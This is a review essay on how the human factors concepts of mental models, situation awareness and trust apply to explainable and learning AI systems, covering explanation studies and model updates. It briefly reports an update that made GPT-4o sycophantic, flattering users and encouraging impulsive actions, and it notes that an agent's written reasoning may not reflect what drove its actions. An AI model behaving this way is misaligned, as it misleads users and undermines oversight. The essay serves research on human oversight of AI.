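# Mental models, situation awareness and trust in explainable AI: which human factors concepts need revision

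## Three human factors concepts and the problem of explaining AI

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and how to design machines accordingly. Much of its research concerns automation, such as autopilots, the control systems of chemical plants and power grids, and more recently cars that steer themselves. In most of these settings, the machine does the routine work and a person supervises it, watching for problems and taking over when they occur. To explain why supervisors succeed or fail, researchers use three concepts: the supervisor's mental model of the system, awareness of the situation, and trust in the system.

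Explainable AI (XAI), a younger field than human factors, develops methods that give people information about why an AI system behaves as it does and how it will behave. XAI researchers adopted the human factors concepts to define what an explanation should achieve and to measure whether it did. But human factors researchers had developed those concepts for machines whose behaviour engineers fixed at design time, such as an autopilot that behaved the same way from one day to the next. A system that learns from data may change its behaviour over time, and its developers often can't say what it bases its outputs on. A growing number of these systems also plan and act for themselves. It is an open question whether the concepts still apply to systems that learn from data.

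### Why supervising automation is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that better automation can make the supervisor's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and makes it oscillate. A former expert who now only monitors the process may therefore have become a novice, and he discovers this when the process is already misbehaving and needs unusual handling. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator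 who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time to do so.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep monitoring a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Nor does giving the job to someone unskilled. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that such a person would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

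Bainbridge saw a worse problem beneath these practical ones. The firm installed the computer because it makes decisions faster or better than the operator, so the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She concluded that if a person must follow the details, the computer has to make decisions by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is not the best way technically. Her paper was about process control, but this argument is very close to the case for explainable AI.

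In the out-of-the-loop problem, people who supervise automation lose track of what is going on and cannot step in well when they need to. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, generalised it in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley attributes the problem to a combination of poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and loss of mental engagement. She cites a count of 26 major air carrier accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly.

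A count like that leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, so it can't show that automation made flying more dangerous. The conundrum is a claim about the state of the person, and it can hold even if automation made flying safer overall. Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", which Endsley also discusses, describes how automation can both improve performance in routine conditions and make failures worse in unusual ones.

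Endsley thinks nearly all of this applies to AI, because the problem comes from what automation does to the person's role, and the role is the same whether engineers wrote the machine's rules or an algorithm learned them. This seems right but incomplete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own. Users approve one request after another until they stop reading what they approve, and programmers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports, but the pattern is the one Bainbridge described.

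Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, lists the differences that learning makes: the system has no ready-made rules to show anyone, and its behaviour may change monthly, weekly or even daily. She says of the people who work with it, "Can't just train once and be done".

### Three concepts and one driver

A mental model is a person's set of lasting beliefs about how a system works and when it succeeds or fails. Situation awareness means perceiving what is relevant in the current situation, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

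A driver has owned a car with lane-keeping for a year. A camera finds the painted lines, and the steering holds the car between them. She believes that the system copes with rain and gentle bends but loses the lines in snow. This belief is her mental model of the system, and she keeps it even when she isn't driving. This evening she drives into roadworks, where a crew has painted yellow lines across the old white ones. Her situation awareness includes whether she has noticed the yellow lines and whether she understands that the car is still following the white ones and will steer towards the barrier in a few seconds. It will be different a minute later. Her trust is her willingness to leave the steering to the car, knowing that she could get hurt.

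A driver can have an accurate mental model of an automated steering system, good situation awareness, or trust in the system without having the other two. She may know that the system handles roadworks badly but miss the roadworks ahead because she is looking at her phone. She may see every line on the road but mispredict what the car will do because she wrongly believes that its camera detects yellow lines best. Mental models commonly matter in this way, since they direct attention and supply the expectations that people use to predict what will happen next. Or she may understand both the system and the scene but refuse to let the car steer because it once frightened her. Whether she actually lets the car steer is a separate matter, called reliance, and a tired driver may rely on a system that she doesn't much trust.

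Actual drivers can't reliably tell whether their situation awareness has improved or worsened. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley reports, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% over-reliance, and 15% mind-wandering and fatigued driving. These are all self-reports, so they don't establish how aware the drivers actually were. Still, both the reported benefits and the reported problems may be partly real. Endsley suggests that awareness becomes more variable, improving when drivers use their freedom to look around and worsening when their minds drift.

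### From rule traces to "appropriate trust"

People have wanted AI to explain itself for about as long as practical AI has existed. The standard early example is MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. It was an expert system, which means it used rules its builders had acquired from specialists, and it attached a number to each conclusion for the strength of the evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how its explanations worked. MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, broke it into subgoals, and recorded every goal and rule it tried in a tree. The doctor could type WHY to move up the tree to the purpose of the current step, or HOW to move down to the grounds for a conclusion.

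In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When she entered WHY, it displayed Rule 037. MYCIN had already established the organism's gram stain, its rod shape and its response to oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, the rule gave "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up the rule that used the family to identify the organism. When the doctor entered HOW for the gram stain, the answer was that she had supplied it herself.

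MYCIN could explain its advice simply by translating the rules that produced it into English and printing them. The results were still disappointing. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) credits such traces with improving trust and insight but finds that they rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. Someone who wanted to know about one step in the reasoning could be given every step.

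Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, divide the later history into generations. Builders of second-generation systems tried to fit explanations to the user's knowledge and goals, and to say why the system had rejected the alternatives. Expert systems then fell out of favour, and an "Explainability Winter", in the review's term, lasted from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. The third generation arrived in the mid-2010s with deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Its researchers started from a worse position than MYCIN's builders, because a neural network contains no rules to print. Mueller and colleagues expected them to repeat the early mistakes, above all neglecting who the user is and what she is trying to do.

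Much of that third wave had a single sponsor, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust includes knowing when to doubt a system, whereas a programme aimed at more trust could succeed by making users credulous. The work ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

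In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha called for experiments with people to test whether explanations work, and rejected automatic scoring. Their framework measures user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance and trust, with error correction as an extra. They assume that explanations improve the user's mental model, and that a better model leads to better performance and appropriate trust. Mental models and trust are therefore central to this framework, but situation awareness is not among its measures. Situation awareness reached AI mainly through research on display transparency, which means real-time information about what a system is doing, how well, and what it will do next. At a 2019 National Academies panel, *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, Endsley argued that supervisors need this information more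 than explanations, which tend to arrive late and to be both vague and too complicated.

The DARPA programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA summary of the results, that users preferred systems that gave explanations along with decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could reduce performance. The finding about preference is the least informative, since people can like an explanation that misleads them. About 10,800 of the participants did the experiments without a researcher present, often on crowdwork sites. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist on the programme's own explanation team, warned at the 2019 panel that the habit of enlarging samples was producing statistically significant effects that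 might not matter in practice.

### The main kinds of explanation

Six kinds of information turn up again and again in this research.

- Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to an output: low income counted most against this loan applicant, a short employment record somewhat less.
- A saliency map (or heat map) colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output.
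- Explanation by example shows the user similar cases that the system has learned from, such as chest images with and without a collapsed lung.
- A counterfactual states what change to the input would have changed the output: with a slightly higher income, the applicant would have got the loan.
- A confidence score is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct.
- A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that the model generates on the way to an answer or an action.

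Confidence scores fit awkwardly among explanations because they give no reasons. Strictly, they belong with display transparency. Gunning and Aha use the output "This is a cat (p = 0.93)" to illustrate what users had before explainable AI, and contrast it with an output that mentions fur, whiskers and claws. Scores are still worth showing because the National Academies report lists a system's confidence among the things a supervisor must know for situation awareness.

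Written reasoning raises a different difficulty. MYCIN's conclusions came from its rules, but a language model's conclusions may not come from the steps it writes out, even though they are in plain English like MYCIN's. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. Saliency maps can be misread in a similar but milder way. Hoffman complained at the National Academies panel that researchers describe them as showing what the machine "pays attention to", a phrase that describes numerical influence as if it were human psychology.

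Most of these explanations are also local, meaning that they concern one output. A mental model is general, so a user who receives only local explanations has to work out the system's overall strengths and weaknesses from single cases. Mueller and colleagues stress that a justification of one decision gives different information from an account of how the system works. The National Academies committee concluded that in fast-moving work, explanations mostly improve the mental model a person brings to the next occasion, while the decision at hand depends on what the display shows now. The driver approaching the barrier, for example, cannot use a paragraph about why the camera selected the white line.

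### Three possible verdicts

Identifying which part of an old concept fails when applied to AI is harder than declaring the whole concept obsolete. One possibility is that the concept needs no revision. Endsley holds this view of the out-of-the-loop problem, arguing that it is caused by the supervisor's role rather than by how the machine is built.

A concept may keep its definition but need new content or new measures. For example, after a manufacturer updates its lane-keeping software, a driver's mental model is still a set of lasting beliefs about the system. But those beliefs should now include the fact that the system changes, and a questionnaire written for the old software would count some of the driver's correct answers as wrong.

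The remaining possibility is that a concept needs redefinition because it rests on an assumption that is false of learning systems. To show that AI in particular forces a redefinition, a critic has to find an assumption that held for older automation but fails for systems that learn, and show that the definition itself depends on it, not just the usual way of measuring. Hoffman criticizes the idea of trust "calibration", the matching of a person's trust to what the system can do. He argues that the metaphor treats trust as a single state that develops until it settles at some point on a scale, whereas people hold a shifting mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in a machine's various functions. If he is right, the same objection applies to ordinary autopilots, so it doesn't show that learning systems require a new definition.

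## Mental models: what users believe about how an AI system works

In 1943, before psychologists used the term "mental model", Kenneth Craik described thought as working with "small-scale models" of reality. Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory on the idea in the early 1980s. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, defines a mental model as knowledge that a person uses to describe, explain and predict how something behaves. Most human factors researchers use this definition, which draws on Johnson-Laird, on the psychologist Donald Norman, and on William Rouse and Nancy Morris, who wrote about people controlling engineered systems. This knowledge is long-term, unlike situation awareness, which can be out of date within seconds.

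These writers did not expect the knowledge to be accurate. Norman thought that most mental models contain shortcuts, large gaps and a lot of uncertainty, citing people who press the clear key on a calculator far more often than they need to. Rouse and Morris noted that the models researchers attributed to expert controllers differed systematically from the true model of the system. Nobody can hold an accurate mental model of a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, but this is a weak objection to applying the concept to AI, because people operate oil refineries without an accurate model of them either.

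### Using a system, understanding it, and knowing when it errs

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two types of mental model. Someone with a functional model knows how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while someone with a structural model knows how and why it works. Neither type quite covers knowing when the system gets things wrong, which *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines.

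Suppose a hospital buys a neural network that flags collapsed lungs on chest images. A technician knows how to load an image and read the result. A visiting engineer knows that the network multiplies pixel values by weights learned in training. A doctor has noticed over the past year that the network misses small collapses in patients imaged lying down. The doctor didn't need to know about the weights to notice this, and the engineer could study them for a long time without finding it out.

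Researchers use "mental model" for all of this knowledge, so one experiment can find that better mental models help people and another can find that they don't, without the two results contradicting each other.

### The case for teaching people how a system works

The classic argument for structural knowledge assumes that the system has a stable mechanism, that a person can learn a simplified version of it, and that this version lets the person predict what the system will do, including when it will fail. In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, a novice believes that a computer remembers her typing once she presses "save". Her model is crude, but it lets her predict that switching the computer off before saving will lose her work. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control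 were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only how to operate it.

A neural network is more stable than people tend to assume. Once training stops, its weights stay fixed, and the same image produces the same output until the developers update the network. A language model is less predictable. The software around it usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different text. Rismani and colleagues argue that this randomness, together with frequent updates, makes it hard to determine what a "correct" mental model would be. The updates are the more serious difficulty, because people have good mental models of random things such as dice.

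The premise about simplification is less secure, because it held for older automation but fails for systems that learn. Norman distinguished the system itself, the engineer's model of it (the design documents), the user's model, and the researcher's model of the user's model. With an autopilot, a trainer can start from the engineer's model and leave things out. With a neural network, the design documents cover the architecture and the training procedure but not what the network learned, so there is no ready account of its behaviour to simplify. XAI methods are meant to supply that account, and their designers have to decide how much of the truth to include.

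### How sound and how complete?

Kulesza and colleagues distinguished two properties of an explanation. Soundness is how accurately each part of the explanation describes the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). Replacing a complicated calculation with a simple rule makes an explanation less sound, and leaving out part of the calculation makes it less complete.

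They tested the two properties on a music recommender. It found listeners with similar taste, took artists from their playlists, and used 100 decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no tests) that voted on which songs to recommend. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each one. The most sound explanation showed a sample of the actual trees. A less sound one showed a single tree that approximated them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one test, such as loudness. The researchers varied completeness by adding or removing information, including an overview of the whole process. They scored each person's mental model from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements and subtracting incorrect ones.

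Three of the four best mental model scores came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. The researchers had expected these explanations to overload people and medium ones to work best, but most people who got medium explanations scored near the bottom. People whose explanations were sound but not complete pored over the detailed trees, and their mental models were among the worst. Explanations that were complete but not sound produced fairly good mental models, though people had little trust in the explanations. One participant couldn't see why the system kept "going back to" loudness and never used energy.

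With four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs in front of them. This finding seems the most likely to generalise.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger study with 124 people, none of them computer science majors. They watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map at each of 14 decision points. The program had learned by trial and error to estimate Q(s, a), the total future score it could expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and it took the action with the highest estimate. A single number gives no reasons. The researchers therefore divided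 the score into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts, and trained a separate network to estimate each type, so that

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

They displayed the six parts as bars, which let people compare the drawbacks and benefits of each action. As a second explanation, they made saliency maps by altering one property of an object on the map, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the estimates changed. One group of participants saw the bars, one saw the saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

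Afterwards everyone described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither (p = .005). People also learned different things from each explanation. Of the 46 participants who said that the program was maximising its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it played differently when it was about to be destroyed, 10 had seen the maps. Only eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, spotted a flaw in the program's estimates, which included heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when the target was an enemy. They could hardly have found the flaw by watching, because the program never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option.

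### Describing a system is not predicting it

Sound and complete explanations can therefore improve people's descriptions of a system. The classic argument also depends on explanations improving prediction, and the evidence for that is weaker. Participants in the game study predicted the program's target at every decision point before seeing it, and no group showed any sign of improving over the session. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer report of the study, adds that people with both explanations, who gave the best descriptions, predicted worse than every other group in some situations and reported a disproportionately high mental workload. Participants had little practice, with only fourteen predictions in varied situations, so these results don't prove that the explanations were useless for prediction.

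Rismani and colleagues tested the argument on a language model and measured oversight directly. They recruited 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools and gave each of them 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences on request. Half had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the rest had watched a nine-minute video that also explained that a language model generates likely continuations of the text and that the software filters them before displaying a few. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. They predicted that people who understood the mechanism would accept fewer of the faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes.

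The longer video improved understanding, as measured by a short quiz. But the people who watched it submitted letters with more errors per word, a moderate difference (d = 0.67), and accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also found the assistant somewhat easier to use, although this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The groups did not differ in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the quality of their letters apart from the errors. The researchers cautiously suggest that learning how the assistant worked made it seem more competent and led people to trust it too much.

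The harm may not be real. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group with basic instructions and 11% of those accepted by the group that knew the mechanism. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people with basic instructions were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on which suggestions people accepted, but the error count for the finished letters also includes mistakes that people typed themselves, which the checks they describe don't cover.

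It is safer to conclude that knowing the mechanism did not improve oversight. This is not very surprising, because knowing that a language model produces likely continuations, as the video taught, doesn't help people tell which of five suggestions contains a mistake, particularly when a separate step inserted the mistakes. Participants didn't need that help to realize there were errors, since all of them noticed that some suggestions had them. They differed in whether they checked, and there is little reason to expect a lesson about language models to make people proofread.

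### The error boundary

If the point of a mental model is to know when to step in, it makes sense to aim at that knowledge directly. Bansal and colleagues do this for cases where an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. For an input *x*, the system recommends *h(x)*. Its error boundary is a function

f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F},

which gives T where the recommendation is correct and F where it is wrong. The user's mental model is then a function as well:

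m: x′ → {T, F}.

Here T means that she trusts the system on that input, and F means that she does not. The features of the case that she can see, *x′*, may differ from the ones the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets even though his records don't mention it. She follows bad advice when *m* gives T and *f* gives F, and rejects good advice when *m* gives F and *f* gives T.

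On this definition, two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. One might fail only on older patients with high blood pressure, while another fails just as often on patients with nothing obvious in common. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious if a short rule describes it, and stochastic if errors don't follow the rule reliably. They expected people to learn a boundary best when its rule was short and reliable, and to do worse as the number of visible features grew.

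They tested this with a game about a factory line. An object appeared, a simulated AI called Marvin judged whether it was defective, and the player could accept the judgement or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. Twenty-five paid online workers played each version of the game.

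People did learn to predict Marvin's errors. In one version Marvin failed on small circles, and one worker's record shows how she discovered this. She lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on small red circles. Then she lost money on small blue ones. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake, and from then on she played perfectly. Workers earned more when a single condition described the errors than when two alternative conditions did, and less when the objects had more features.

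Workers had the most trouble when the boundary of the error region was unreliable. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the region and never outside it, the share of workers choosing correctly still rose towards 100%. When it failed on 85% inside and 15% outside, the share stayed near 50%. The payoffs may account for some of this difference. Accepting only makes sense if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. With a 15% failure rate outside the region, accepting there earns an average of one cent per object, compared with four cents when Marvin never fails there. Workers in that version therefore had less incentive to learn the rule, which was also harder. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

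*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports similar benefits in a combat game. The researchers sabotaged AI players so that they stopped fighting under particular conditions, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. People who worked out the condition were better at choosing when to use the AI. They also found ways to keep it working, such as using their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. A function that returns only "trust" or "do not trust" doesn't capture how people who know why an input is bad can sometimes change it.

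These studies suggest that the definition of a mental model can stay as it is, because it has always included beliefs about when a system fails. The assumption that people will form those beliefs by learning how the system works needs revising, and so does the habit of treating a good description of the mechanism as proof of a good mental model.

The revision also has limits. Bansal and colleagues had in mind systems that choose from a fixed set of answers, with feedback after each choice. A language model accepts any text, and its output may be partly right, or correct but useless. Its users often get no feedback, since someone who doesn't know the answer to her question may never learn that the reply was wrong. Replacing T and F with a probability, which Bansal and colleagues mention as an option, would account for the randomness but not the missing feedback. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026),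 a human factors conference paper, notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

Users who learn a boundary from experience make mistakes along the way. Each mistake cost 16 cents in the factory game, but mistakes would be much more serious in a hospital. The best remaining argument for structural knowledge is that it can help users anticipate failures before experiencing them. Someone who knows that a car finds its lane with a camera can predict trouble in snow before driving in it. Facts about a mechanism are useful when they support such predictions, and "it has no access to today's news" supports more of them than "it predicts the next word". Boundaries also move when developers update a system, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) studies using the same definition.

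### First impressions

Nourani, Roy and colleagues, in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested whether it matters which of an AI system's successes and failures a user sees first, since nobody controls that order outside a laboratory game. Students checked whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on the use of pineapples, using an AI system that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The system recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Half the students began with rules that exposed its strengths, and the other half with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Within each half, some students saw explanations, which included confidence scores and the video segments behind each answer. The analysis covered 110 people.

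People who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than those who saw its strengths first, apparently because they relied more on what they saw themselves. But they underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at, which the other group judged more accurately. The group with the better mental model, at least of the system's strengths, therefore did worse at the task. Explanations did not remove the effect of order.

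Neither group judged the weaknesses better than the other. Nourani and colleagues think this is because of how people searched. The system sorted videos into matches and non-matches, and there were usually far fewer matches. Users could easily catch a video wrongly placed among the matches, but they rarely looked for matches the system had missed. If that is right, people had little chance to learn the half of the error boundary that concerns missed matches, however long they used the system.

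### Measuring what people believe

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed measures for each step by which DARPA's programme assumed explanations would lead to better performance. They presented this chain of steps as a hypothesis, so each step needs its own measure. The later version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), lists eleven ways to elicit a person's mental model, three of which are especially relevant here.

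In a prediction task, the user sees new cases and predicts what the system will do. The task is quick and easy to score, but the result depends on which cases the researcher picks, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), which re-analyses data from the strategy game, notes that players had four options, so blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends also asking people how confident they are and why they chose their answer.

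In retrospection, people describe how the system works, or how they reasoned about it, after using it. Kulesza and Anderson both relied on such descriptions. These descriptions are rich but slow to analyse, and they favour articulate people. In a diagramming task, the user draws the system's parts and their connections. Researchers can break the drawing into separate claims and count how many also appear in an expert's account. For example, an expert's three-sentence explanation of cruise control yields ten concepts and six claims.

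These methods can give conflicting results. *Measures for explainable AI* cites one study in which people with better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well while understanding it poorly. It therefore recommends using more than one method. Asking questions can also change the beliefs a researcher wants to measure. The review of shared mental models points out that a question about how far an AI can be trusted may make the person more suspicious of it.

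Asking people whether they understand the system is the easiest method, but a poor one. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth": people think they understand how everyday devices work until they have to explain them, and then rate their understanding lower. Explanations of AI seem able to produce the same illusion. Nourani and colleagues showed people video frames and asked whether the system would count each one as a match for a given search. People who had used the system with explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for people who had used it without them and 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their answers.

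A questionnaire would probably have recorded this as a success. *Measures for explainable AI* includes the statement "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" in its satisfaction scale, but also warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed. Having people write an explanation in their own words helps correct their overconfidence and gives the researcher a written answer to score.

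Even a good prediction task may test the wrong belief. Participants in the game and kitchen studies predicted what the system would do, but someone can know what a system will output without knowing whether the output will be right. To measure beliefs about the error boundary, researchers have to ask participants whether the system will be correct on a new case. Nourani and colleagues came close by asking people to estimate how accurately the system recognised carrots and pineapples. Bansal and colleagues inferred the belief from whether players accepted Marvin's judgement. However, a player who thinks Marvin is probably right should still press the button if she thinks the chance of that is below 80%, because her choice depends on the size of the penalty as well as on her mental model.

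## Outdated mental models: what happens when the system changes

A doctor may learn that one version of a neural network misses small lung collapses in patients imaged lying down. If the manufacturer retrains the network on more images of such patients, it may stop missing those collapses and start missing others. The doctor's belief would then be out of date, and she may have no way of knowing.

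Older automation could change too. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to the 737 MAX without describing it in the pilots' manual, and Endsley uses that aircraft as an example in discussing transparency. The main difference with learning systems is that they change more often. An airline can retrain its pilots when it buys a new aircraft, but a hospital whose system changes every week can't retrain its doctors each time.

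### Six ways behaviour can change

| Change | What happens | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Developers train the model again on newer data and release the result | Often nothing, unless they announce it |
| Continual learning | New cases feed into the model all the time | Very little, since there is no date on which it changed |
| Replacement of the model | A different model takes over behind the same product | Usually a new name and a different style |
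| Memory and personalisation | The system stores facts about the user and fits its replies to them | Mentions of earlier conversations, but no neutral version to compare with |
| Altered instructions or tools | Developers rewrite the hidden text that steers a model, change its settings or connect it to new software | New tools, but rarely new instructions |
| A changing world | The model stays the same while the cases it handles change | Changes in the cases, if she thinks to connect them with the system |

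Replacing the AI model is usually the only system change that users can easily see. An AI agent's plans can also change within a single task, but keeping track of those changes involves situation awareness rather than mental models.

A changing world differs from the other cases because nobody has altered the system. Researchers call this problem dataset shift, where the data a system receives in use no longer match the data it learned from. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives three medical examples. A hospital replaces its record-keeping software, so patients' notes reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people move into the area. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more people come in worried that they have it. With the new software, two patients who look identical to the doctor can be different inputs to the model, so the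 error boundary she has learned moves. In the other two examples, the model may handle each kind of patient as before, but the kinds it handles badly may become more common. The doctor's beliefs about single cases would then still be correct, but she would misjudge how often the system fails.

Copies of one system can also come to behave differently. If two hospitals retrain the same model on their own patients, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses from the same findings. With personalisation, an assistant could differ for every user, and colleagues would find it harder to pool what they have learned about its failures.

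However, some changes over time come from the user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, some with personalisation and some without. Several changes in how people dealt with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the model was personalised.

### Noticing a change and locating it

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. The model's weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company had made three changes to the software around the model, each affecting different users at different times. In one of the changes, on March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because the interface seemed to freeze during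 long pauses. In another, on April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse in combination with other changes to the instructions, and withdrew it four days later.

Users were right that something had changed, but they reported very different symptoms. Anthropic also had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. If the developer can't tell a real change from noise, a single user has little chance of doing so, particularly when the system's answers vary anyway.

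Users can also misread a change because it is pleasant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. During those days, a user who had learned to treat the model's praise as a sign of quality would have been relying on an outdated mental model, and could easily have taken the extra praise as proof that their ideas had improved.

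People may also notice a real change and misdescribe it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, many users protested that its successors lacked its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. Average empathy scores were almost the same, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

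This doesn't prove the users were mistaken. A language model did the scoring, all the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, and GPT-5-mini is one of the smaller models of its generation. Users may have been reacting to a difference in manner that the scoring didn't capture. But if Keeman and Keeman are right, users who felt the change misinterpreted it and missed a difference that mattered more for their safety.

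### Update opacity

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't say why the current version of a model gives output *y* for input *x* when an earlier version gave *z* for the same input. This differs from the usual black-box problem with neural networks, which concerns one version at a time. A doctor might have a good explanation of today's output and still not know why the model gave a different one for the same input last month.

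Suppose a clinician enters a patient's findings and accepts the system's diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient who is identical in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. She now has reason to worry that the first patient was misdiagnosed, but she can't assume that the newer answer is better. Adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, overall or for particular groups of patients, and even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

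Hatherley argues that updating a model can cause errors even when it improves the model. Users learn from experience when to rely on a system. An update changes where the system fails, but users keep relying on it as they did before until they learn the new pattern. Meanwhile, they make mistakes they wouldn't have made with the old version. He thinks update opacity prolongs this period because people who don't understand what changed in the system's reasoning adapt more slowly. Some may simply defer to the system because they are tired or assume the latest version must be the best.

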